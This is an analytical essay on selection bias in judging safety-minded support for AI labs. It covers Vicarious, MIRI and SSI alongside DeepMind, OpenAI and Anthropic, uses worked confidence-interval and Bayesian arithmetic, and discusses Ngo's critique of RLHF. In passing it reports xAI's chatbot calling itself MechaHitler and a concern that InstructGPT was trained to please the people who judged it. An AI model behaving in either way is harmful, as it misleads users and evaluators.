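If one does happen, the figure is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.22) = 45 per cent. Records of how Anthropic changed its rivals' plans could change a careful judge's estimate much more than either outcome would.

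## Safety-motivated labs that did not become leaders

In explaining its 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs most worth being close to, and thought the company Vicarious might belong with them. Hardly anyone now mentions Vicarious in arguments about early lab support. People compare DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because they succeeded. Choosing cases by how they turned out is called selection on success, and it leaves out the failures.

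### Vicarious, 2010 to 2022

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010, the year DeepMind started. Both companies aimed to build AGI and took ideas from neuroscience. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund supplied most of DeepMind's first money and also led Vicarious's first institutional round, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012). Dustin Moskovitz took part in that round, as did Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI twelve years later.

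In August 2012 Moskovitz's investment firm, Good Ventures (2012), led a further round of $15 million, and he joined the board. The firm promised all its earnings to a charitable foundation run by his fiancée, Cari Tuna. Tuna said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". Her statement resembles Jaan Tallinn's later argument for displacing investors who don't care about safety, but neither she nor Moskovitz mentioned any danger in the announcement.

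Elon Musk joined a $40 million funding round for Vicarious in March 2014. That June, he told interviewers that he had invested in Vicarious and DeepMind to watch the technology, which might turn out to be dangerous, and not for the return. When they asked what he could do about the danger, he said he didn't know. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies threats to human survival, also noted his motive for investing.

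Some people in the safety community noticed the 2012 round and had the same argument about it that people later had about OpenAI. In the LessWrong discussion *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, one reader doubted that the company was aiming for AGI, and another complained of buzzwords. Someone asked how Thiel could reconcile the investment with his donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Others guessed that he thought AGI was far off, that he gave to the institute as a hedge, or that a stake would give him influence over the company.

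Vicarious tried to copy how the brain's cortex processes what the eyes see. In 2013 it announced software that could correctly read at least 90 per cent of the characters in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Luis von Ahn, a pioneer of CAPTCHAs, was unimpressed and counted about 50 similar claims in ten years. Vicarious published the work in *Science* in 2017. Phoenix, one of its founders, told High (2016), in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, that the company's greatest value would come from AGI. In Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, he predicted that the first human-level AI could help solve problems such as curing cancer within hours or days.

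Vicarious later turned to industrial robots. Its website presented them as a step towards human-level AI, much as Amazon had started with books. The site also put the company's total funding at more than $250 million. The robots didn't help it raise more, and a former board member recalled that investors valued the company less once it had a little revenue.

Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics company, bought Vicarious in April 2022 for an undisclosed price, according to The American Bazaar. The sale came seven months before ChatGPT's release. Phoenix and most of the team went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind. Jack Clark (2022), who had helped found Anthropic the year before, gave the sale two short paragraphs in *Import AI 293*, writing that Vicarious had spent "the better part of a decade trying to build superintelligence".

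In 2012, an investor who cared about safety would have struggled to tell whether Vicarious or DeepMind would become important. The main technical difference was that Vicarious modeled its methods more closely on the brain, while DeepMind made more use of the cruder artificial neural networks that later proved more successful. Even in 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that it lacked the information to be confident about Vicarious, because the company published so little. Yet Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had joined Vicarious's board in 2012, and the company still listed him among its directors and advisers years later. Directors have to keep secrets, so this may have been proper, but it is a reason not to assume that a funder knows everything the people close to it know.

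### What missing failures do to a lesson

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can look better than they are when failed firms disappear from view, even if those practices make no difference to average performance. Vicarious learning means learning from other people's experience.

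Suppose 100 firms follow a bold strategy, and half gain 20 while the other half lose 20 and close. Another 100 firms are cautious and neither gain nor lose. Both strategies average zero, but someone who studies only the surviving firms sees bold ones that gained 20 and cautious ones that gained nothing, and concludes that boldness pays.

Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker praised these entrepreneurs for persisting after failures and winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that founders needed the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since a bad project can't lose much money if its founder gives up or wins no support. Thiel praised Demis Hassabis for this kind of persistence. Phoenix and George also persisted, for twelve years, and won support from Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg.

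Adding the failures to the data solves only part of the problem. Denrell told Krakovsky that people describe the same behaviour as visionary after a success and reckless after a failure. If Vicarious had become a leader, people would probably now see its secrecy as prudence about a dangerous technology.

Denrell studied business performance, so his results apply to AI safety only with a change. An investor counts a leading lab as a success, but a critic of the AI race may think the best outcome for a lab is to fail quietly. A sample of leading labs therefore makes support for labs appear to have large effects, but not necessarily good ones.

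Looking only at the leading labs may also make commercial drift seem inevitable. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came to depend on a large technology company, and critics treat this as a pattern. But if a lab needs such a company's money to lead the field, every leader will have taken it, however many other labs refused. Labs that never led the field provide a partial check on the critics' claim. Vicarious supports it, since it turned to products and became part of Alphabet, but MIRI stayed a non-profit.

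Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* takes its evidence from the three leading companies. This evidence suits his history of how alignment researchers advanced AI, because labs that fell behind advanced it very little. It gives weaker support to his argument that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, because measuring that tendency requires also counting the projects that came to nothing.

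### Other candidates

MIRI is the hardest omitted case to classify, because it planned to build AI but was a research institute, not a company. Ngo believes MIRI thought ordinary neural networks were probably impossible to align, and saw this as a reason to try to build AGI itself on a better theory. Around 2013, MIRI planned for a small team to make a self-improving AI with good goals. That year it shifted from public outreach to the mathematics of such a system, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People who followed MIRI closely disagree about how long the plan lasted. By one second-hand account, it was still recruiting for a serious push towards AGI after 2015.

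MIRI planned to work out the theory before building an AI system, but the theory proved too hard. The plan's defenders say that it failed safely, because MIRI had built nothing dangerous by then. A lab that starts by training large models may already have built something dangerous by the time its plan fails.

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, seven months after he voted to dismiss Altman. Hetzner (2024) reports that the founders chose the name to reflect the company's purpose, so their safety motive is on record. The money, however, came from ordinary venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described a possible valuation of $30 billion for a company with no product ready to sell. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported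 that the company had raised $7 billion and that one investor expected its first model within about a week. It is too early to call this lab a failure, since OpenAI had not yet described GPT-1 at the same age.

Musk's xAI counts as safety-motivated only if a founder's fears about AI are enough, and a founder with such fears doesn't necessarily run a careful lab. In 2023 Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he started xAI the same year. In July 2025 its model Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on an index of many benchmarks, so a list of leaders drawn up that month might have included xAI. That same month, xAI's chatbot caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler.

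Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others started in 2022 to work on alignment, fits the label better. It has never been close to leading the field. Other labs had similar technical ambitions but no obvious safety motive. Clark mentions Numenta, where George had worked before Vicarious, and Adept, which former Google, DeepMind and OpenAI researchers launched in 2022 with $65 million. Including them would broaden the question to AI start-ups in general.

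Refusals to support a lab are even easier to overlook than failed labs. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky publicly explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Founders Fund declined to lead DeepMind's third round, and Wei Dai chose not to invest in Anthropic. There is little public record of other refusals. Open Philanthropy turns down most of the opportunities it sees, and its staff complain that outsiders usually guess the reasons wrong. No public record shows whether it ever considered a grant to Vicarious. Investors who passed on DeepMind have had to explain themselves because it succeeded, but investors are rarely asked why they passed on a company that failed.

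### Three rules for drawing the reference class

The cases can be sorted by result, by motive or by decision. Sorting by motive depends on whose motive counts and when they recorded it. A strict rule requires a backer to have given a safety reason within about a year of offering support. OpenAI meets it because of its founders' emails and the 2017 grant page, Vicarious because of Musk's interview, and MIRI because its donors gave money for work on AI risk. DeepMind and Anthropic do not, since Tallinn's explanations date from 2023. A rule that excludes Anthropic is plainly too strict, but it shows how much of the usual story depends on later recollection. A looser rule also accepts founders' motives and later accounts.

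For the last rule, the table counts one decision for each backer and lab, and leaves out repeat investments:

- **DeepMind:** Thiel, Musk and Tallinn.
- **OpenAI:** Musk, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.
- **Anthropic:** Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX.
- **Vicarious:** Thiel's fund, Moskovitz and Musk.
- **MIRI:** Thiel and Open Philanthropy.

| Rule | Count | How many led the field | Apparent lesson |
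|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that became leaders | 3 | 3 | Backing a lab creates a powerful competitor |
| Labs backed with safety reasons at the time, strict version | 3: OpenAI, Vicarious, MIRI | 1 | Most backed labs change little |
| The same rule, loose version | 8: the strict three plus DeepMind, Anthropic, Conjecture, Safe Superintelligence and xAI | 3 | A lab that leads is the exception, though some are still young |
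| Separate decisions to support a lab | At least 14 | 9 went to labs that later led | The terms of support matter, and influence seldom lasts |

The count of decisions is a minimum, because private donations and informal help leave few traces, but it still allows a comparison of what each backer received. Four of the labs had a board member whom safety-minded backers trusted: Tallinn at DeepMind, Karnofsky at OpenAI, Moskovitz at Vicarious and Luke Muehlhauser at Anthropic. None of them still holds the seat. DeepMind and Vicarious were sold, Karnofsky left over a conflict of interest, and Muehlhauser also left. A board seat can end whether the lab succeeds or fails, which is easy to miss when OpenAI is the only example.

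Counting decisions makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Thiel, Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz (whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy's grants) account for 13 of the 14 decisions, so these are far from 14 independent tests.

### The average lab and the average leader

Suppose that the safety community backs ten labs. Three become leaders and each does 30 units of net harm, while the other seven do none. Someone who looks only at the leaders finds an average harm of

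(3 × 30) ÷ 3 = 30 units per lab.

Someone who looks at every bet finds

(3 × 30 + 7 × 0) ÷ 10 = 9 units per lab.

If each leader instead does 30 units of net good, the average is +30 without the failures and +9 with them. Leaving out the failures exaggerates the average effect of a bet by the same factor in both cases, which favors critics when the leaders do harm and defenders when they do good.

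The total damage is 90 units no matter how many labs are included in the average. A critic asking how much damage the community's support has done overall can therefore ignore Vicarious, if Vicarious really did none. A donor deciding whether to back an eleventh lab needs the average of 9 units per lab, because nobody knows in advance which labs will lead. Someone who wants to know whether labs stay careful once they are powerful should study the leaders, since the others never became powerful. Fowler's claim that profit usually defeats good intentions is partly about how labs behave once they have power, so a list of forgotten labs doesn't refute it.

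The assumption that failed labs do nothing is doubtful. They use up money and researchers that could have gone elsewhere, and their staff may carry on at a leader, as George's group did at DeepMind. They may also train people and publish useful safety work. If the three leaders each do 30 units of good but the seven failures each do 15 units of harm, the average bet becomes

(3 × 30 − 7 × 15) ÷ 10 = −1.5 units.

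An estimate based only on the leaders would then be wrong about whether early support helped or did harm, as well as about how much. Vicarious seems unlikely to have done that much harm. It published little, and its methods were not the ones that drove the later race. The main loss to the safety community was probably whatever else Moskovitz and the other backers would have done with the money.

The fairest reference class is one written down before the results were known. Open Philanthropy's 2017 page comes close, listing two labs that went on to lead and one that didn't. But Open Philanthropy chose those labs partly for their research record, a year after AlphaGo's victory, so the list was already partly selected for success. Donors could do better now by publishing a list of every lab that has raised money on a promise of safety, including Safe Superintelligence, and checking in 2036 how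 all of them have done.

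## What three connected cases can and cannot show

People compare DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because they came to lead the field, which makes them a selected group. Even if they were the right labs to study and the world would have been better without each of them, three bad results would still leave a lot of room for disagreement about what usually happens when worried donors support a lab.

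### How often labs turn out badly

Describing how these three labs turned out requires no statistics, since the answer would be three failures out of three. Using them to advise a donor about a fourth lab does, because the donor needs to know the underlying failure rate. This is the share of labs that would turn out badly if the safety community backed a very large number of them in similar conditions.

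A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the results reasonably well. The exact version works directly with the probabilities of each possible count, because the usual shortcut, a bell curve, is unreliable for three cases. It excludes a low rate if that rate would produce so many failures less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and applies the same cut-off to high rates that would produce so few. If each lab fails with probability *p*, all three fail with probability *p*³, so the lowest rate that stays in the interval satisfies

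*p*³ = 0.025, or *p* ≈ 0.29.

With three failures in three cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 29 to 100 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with about seven labs in ten turning out well. It would take six failures in a row to exclude a failure rate of 50 per cent, and 17 to exclude every rate below 80 per cent.

If one of the three labs is counted as a success, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 9 to 99 per cent. At a rate of 9 per cent, two or more of the three would fail about 2.5 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, at least one would succeed about as rarely. People disagree about Anthropic, so a critic who changed their mind about that one company could be left with almost no information about the rate.

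The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the results came in, and then gives more weight to the rates that predicted the results best. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After three failures out of three, the average of the updated rates is

(3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80 per cent.

This is also the probability that a fourth lab would turn out badly. The middle 95 per cent of the updated distribution runs from about 40 to 99 per cent, so someone who accepts the prior should be 95 per cent confident that the true rate lies in that range. A 95 per cent confidence interval can't be read this way, because the method is only guaranteed to capture the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time over repeated use.

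| Labs that turned out badly | Exact 95% interval | Average with a uniform prior | 95% range with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 80% | 40–99% |
| 2 of 3 | 9–99% | 60% | 19–93% |

The Bayesian range is narrower partly because the prior adds information, and with three cases the choice of prior matters a great deal. Suppose a defender of the labs starts as if two earlier labs had turned out well, which gives an expected failure rate of 25 per cent. A critic starts as if two had turned out badly, which gives 75 per cent. After three failures, the defender should expect a rate of 57 per cent and the critic 86 per cent. Their estimates are closer than before, but the two could still reasonably give a donor different advice.

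### Three labs with a shared history

The three labs are connected, but these calculations treat them as separate tests, like three tosses of a coin. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to stop DeepMind and Google from winning, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several donors backed more than one of the three.

Researchers also carried ideas from one lab to another, as Richard Ngo describes in *What just happened?*, his 2026 history of alignment research at the three companies. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models, because the few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed that an AI needed some kind of body, even a simulated one. Geoffrey Irving then arrived from OpenAI, where he had written a paper arguing that language was enough. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind's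 decision to turn to large language models was therefore partly a result of OpenAI's. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021.

The labs share an outcome as well as a history. If the harm they did was to start a race, counting that race against each lab means counting one event three times. The same applies to the final outcome, since a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would make all three look bad at once.

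The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a set of connected ones. Suppose that there are *n* labs and that the results of any two have correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. When results are connected, their average is less precise, because its variance (a measure of how far it tends to stray from the true value) is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent labs. Dividing the number of labs by this factor gives

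effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Three labs whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent labs. If half of all labs fail, this correlation means that after one lab has failed, the chance that a connected lab will also fail is 75 per cent instead of 50.

| Correlation | Three labs are worth | Ten labs are worth |
|---|---|---|
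| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation is 0.5, even an unlimited number of connected labs would provide no more information than two independent ones. A donor would therefore learn more from one lab with no ties to the others than from seven more founded by former OpenAI staff. Putting 1.5 cases into the confidence interval formula gives only a rough guide, but it reduces the lower bound from 29 to about 9 per cent.

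The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, because three labs are too few to measure it. The formula also assumes that every connection makes the labs' results more alike, but Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's history and set out to do better. If a lab designed to avoid an earlier lab's mistakes fails in the same way, its failure is stronger evidence than the failure of a lab that copied the earlier one.

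### From bad results to bad decisions

A bad result can count as evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision maker knew. Suppose that sound decisions to support a lab end badly 50 per cent of the time and unsound ones 80 per cent of the time, and that a judge starts with even odds that a decision was sound. After one bad result, the probability that it was unsound is

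0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62 per cent.

After three independent bad results it is

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.5³) = 0.512 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 80 per cent.

If the three results depend on each other completely, the first failure guarantees the other two, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 62 per cent. Treating the labs as 1.5 independent cases gives about 67 per cent.

The rise to 80 per cent also holds only if the same way of thinking led to all three decisions, so that they were either all sound or all unsound. This is plausible for Tallinn, who supported each lab. But Thiel's investment in 2010 and FTX's in 2022 had little in common with Open Philanthropy's grant. If different people decided for different reasons, OpenAI's failure is no evidence about Thiel's judgment, and each decision stays at 62 per cent.

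A single document can be worth as much as three independent failures. Suppose that the written case for an unsound grant leaves out the main possible harm 80 per cent of the time, and the written case for a sound one does so 20 per cent of the time. A judge who finds such an omission should move from even odds to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 summary has an omission of this kind, since it did not estimate how much the grant might speed up AI. The percentages are invented, though, and careful grantmakers may discuss a danger in private and leave it out of a public summary. If they do so 60 per cent of the time, the answer falls to 57 per cent. The judge's next step would be to look for the private discussion, which is more promising than waiting for a fourth lab to fail.

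### How to learn from a few cases

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn from rare events, as many organisations have to. They can study the few real events in much more detail, or they can study events that were imagined or nearly happened. The "fewer" in the title refers to this second group, which count as less than one because they never took place.

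Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that as aviation accidents become rarer, people who learn mainly from accidents have less to learn from. It suggests treating a rare event as a detailed story instead of a single data point, and comparing how people with different expertise and backgrounds interpret it. OpenAI is one case in a table of labs, but its history includes founders' emails, tax filings, a grant page and sworn testimony. Readers can check claims about OpenAI against these records. The emails, for instance, show that its founders did think about safety.

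March and colleagues also discuss a conflict between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. An organisation needs a shared account of its past to act, but that account can be false. The safety community has a version of this problem because its members read the same forums and know many of the same people. If a hundred of them conclude that the labs all followed one pattern, they may have heard it from a few influential writers.

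Political scientists use process tracing to find causes within a single case. They break an explanation into steps and ask what evidence each step should have left behind. For example, The Atlantic reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot led OpenAI to hurry the release of ChatGPT. If the report is true, OpenAI's leaders must have heard the rumours before the release. Evidence that they had not would nearly refute the report, while evidence that they had would support it only slightly, because they might have ignored the rumours. This is called a hoop test, because an explanation must pass through the hoop to remain plausible. A message from one leader urging the others to release ChatGPT before Anthropic could act would be a smoking gun. It would nearly prove the report, but its absence would mean little, because people don't write down everything they think.

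The table puts invented numbers on these two tests for a judge who starts with even odds.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the report is true | Chance if it is false | Judge's confidence if the evidence turns up | Confidence if it turns out not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders had heard the rumours | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A message urging a release before Anthropic | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

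Either test could change a judge's view more than another lab's failure would, but observations within a case can also depend on each other. Fifty emails that one side chose for a lawsuit are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. Ten interviews in which former colleagues repeat a story they have often told one another may provide little more evidence than one.

Events that nearly happened can reveal causes that a list of results would miss. *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence* (2025), a study in Administrative Science Quarterly, argues that a decision people expected but never made can still have profound consequences. Musk's failed attempt to buy DeepMind is an example. It doesn't appear in any table of investments, but losing DeepMind to Google gave Musk a reason to help found OpenAI. Near misses are harder to use as a measure of danger, because people can draw opposite conclusions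 from the same one. If Altman's dismissal almost lasted, one person can conclude that a safety-minded board is nearly strong enough to control a company, and another that even a determined board loses.

A lesson from one case applies to others only if the same mechanism operates there. Air accident investigators can learn from a single crash because they can test a part like the one that broke and inspect the same part in other aircraft. Lessons from the three AI companies likewise need a cause that can be checked elsewhere. For example, the claim that leading labs come to depend on large technology companies would be weak if it rested only on three examples, but the cost of training the largest models explains the dependence, and anyone can estimate that cost for a lab that does not exist yet.

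### Ngo's account of the three labs

Ngo argues that people at all three companies justified their work as safety research when in practice it made AI systems more capable.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers presented RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work humans can't easily check. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, DeepMind for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic for the assistant that became Claude. In his view, the more ambitious supervision methods that were supposed to follow mostly never arrived, while RLHF helped make chatbots successful products.

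There is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful. OpenAI reported that the people it employed to compare answers preferred an InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Demis Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail, later said of Sparrow's development, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He had no obvious reason to exaggerate safety researchers' contribution. But Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, thinks that training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, suspects that the InstructGPT comparison overstated the method's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same people who judged it. Ngo accepts that correcting for this might greatly reduce the advantage.

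Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He judges conduct instead, and objects to giving great power to people prone to "pessimization", his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals.

This spares him from describing a world without the labs, but he then has to show that people reasoned badly. One of his examples is the argument about overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could let AI improve very suddenly once somebody learned to use it. Some alignment researchers argued that making progress early was safer because it would use up the stock and slow later progress. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they wanted to work on. They could always imagine a worse alternative, so no outcome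 could prove them wrong.

Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would help to prevent an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. This is nearly conclusive evidence that Altman's argument was insincere, because someone who feared a surplus of chips would have had little reason to build factories to make more. But it doesn't show what Christiano or Irving believed.

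Ngo also sees the similarity of the three labs as significant evidence that alignment researchers there did not mean what they said about safety. Some alignment researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Yet at all three labs, alignment researchers first built larger language models and then added reinforcement learning.

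The connections between the labs weaken this inference. Irving worked at two of the three, and Anthropic's founders had worked with him and Christiano at OpenAI. People who shared an idea would have taken it to their next employer whether or not they were sincere. Sincere people might also have seen no contradiction, since adding a little human feedback to a language model is much less worrying than training an AI from scratch to win rewards. The repetition is fairly good evidence that the idea spread, but it adds little evidence about motives beyond what a single lab could provide.

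### How new facts changed the account

The comments below *What just happened?* show how much one fact can matter in a history of three labs. Ngo had written that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which helped persuade researchers that larger models would keep improving. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the team.

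Another reader told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of mainstream alignment research, had liked the RLHF paper very much. Ngo called this surprising, and it moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight. Someone then established that Yudkowsky had praised a later paper, on training models to summarise text. He liked that its researchers had expected the method to break down under too much pressure and had measured how much it could take. His praise is weaker support for RLHF than Ngo first had reason to think. It still matters, because praise from an opponent before the result was known is harder to explain as self-interest than a defence written afterwards by one of the method's inventors.

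Some evidence suggests that people could see the problems at the time. A researcher who was at OpenAI when it built WebGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, remembers telling everyone involved that the hope of making AI more honest was obviously not a good reason for the project. But the researcher gave this account in 2026, so hindsight may have made the objection seem stronger than it was. An internal message from 2021 making the same objection would settle the question.

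DeepMind's own staff offer less help, because the company discouraged them from talking about danger. A former member of its communications and policy team recalls that in 2018, the guidance for researchers asked about existential risk was to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism. Changing the policy took months of internal argument.

### Three replies to Ngo

Some of Ngo's readers reply that advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment, especially when AI was weak. If so, people who tried equally hard at both would have made more progress on capabilities even without deceiving themselves. MIRI's history fits this explanation, since MIRI avoided both large neural networks and the temptations Ngo describes but did not solve alignment either. The explanation doesn't excuse everyone, because a researcher who knew that capabilities were easier to advance should have expected a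 mixed project to turn out mostly as capabilities work.

Others object that nobody has described a strategy that would have gone better. A reader called Lukas accepted that reasoning about what would otherwise have happened is difficult, but saw no good alternative to it. Ngo replied that it is the researchers' own job to find a better strategy, or else to "go sit on a beach somewhere". Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, says that early in 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish or pursue them, and then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. His example shows that people could refuse to do such work, and also why few did. Neither his experience nor Ngo's can establish whether the world would be safer if many more had refused, because nobody can observe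 what would have happened.

Kulveit mainly argues that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Researchers who saw a way to advance capabilities and didn't pursue it are mostly unknown, and many have deliberately kept quiet, so nobody can say how common Ngo's pattern is.

The third reply is that Anthropic may be better than whatever company would have taken its place, which depends on a probability nobody has measured. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising advanced AI, makes a broader version of this argument by listing ways the present could have been worse. For example, AI systems might have reasoned in a form people couldn't read, or caused far more havoc than they do. Ngo agrees that several things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of them to luck. With only one history, it is hard to separate the effect of luck from that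 of safety work, though dated records of who argued for which design could help in particular cases.

Some replies also concern what Ngo is comparing the safety community with. A reader called Tom distinguished the charge that the community had made the world worse from the narrower charge that it had failed in its aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities. Tom found the second quite plausible. Someone else objected that a group doesn't damage a cause merely by putting some of its effort elsewhere, just as few people would accuse effective altruists of harming farm animals because some of them chose to work on other problems. On this view, the community damaged alignment only if alignment would be in a better state, at today's level of AI, had the community never existed. Tom agreed that alignment was unlikely to have been better off without the community, but thought the community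 would have done better with obvious alternatives, such as staying out of the labs.

### What does not depend on a large sample

Ngo's main historical claim in *What just happened?* is that people who said they were motivated by safety did much of the work that produced the first chatbots at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim needs no confidence interval because it is only about these three companies, and he examines all three. He could be wrong about particular people, as he was about Amodei and the scaling paper, but adding a fourth lab wouldn't make the claim more or less true.

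Ngo's mechanism also holds up well, because there is reason to expect it at other labs. Customers want a model that understands instructions and does what they ask, so research that makes AI follow people's intentions also makes it easier to sell. Marks thinks it "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment will speed up commercial use and therefore capabilities. Ngo is a critic of the labs and Marks works at one, so a mechanism they agree on is probably real. They disagree about what follows from it. Marks says that because the side effect is unavoidable, its presence alone can't show that a piece of research was a mistake, and he would want to compare its size with the benefit.

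Ngo's claim about trust is a prediction that people with a record of defeating their own aims will do it again. It depends on how often such people do, and that rate can't be estimated precisely from three connected companies. The claim is stronger when it concerns one person whose arguments and actions are on record over many years, since each decision is then a separate observation. It is weakest when it concerns the whole community, which includes Kulveit's group as well as OpenAI's leaders.

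Ngo proposes that when people justify a choice by what would otherwise have happened, others should assume they are rationalising unless they have shown a lot of integrity. This rule would discourage convenient excuses, but it should also apply to critics who say that AI would have arrived later without the safety community, because nobody observed that history either. The same goes for the estimate by one of Ngo's readers that the effect was two to four years at most. Ngo mostly avoids such claims by refusing to say whether the acceleration was harmful, so readers go beyond his argument if they cite his essay as proof that the labs did net harm.

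Ngo's most useful proposal would work even for a single lab. He wants people who make complicated decisions to publish the beliefs those decisions depend on, and to say so openly when a belief proves false or they change their minds. He argues that if Amodei had publicly announced that Anthropic did not intend to advance capabilities, its employees and the wider community could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. One dated statement would have been enough to show them that the plan had changed.
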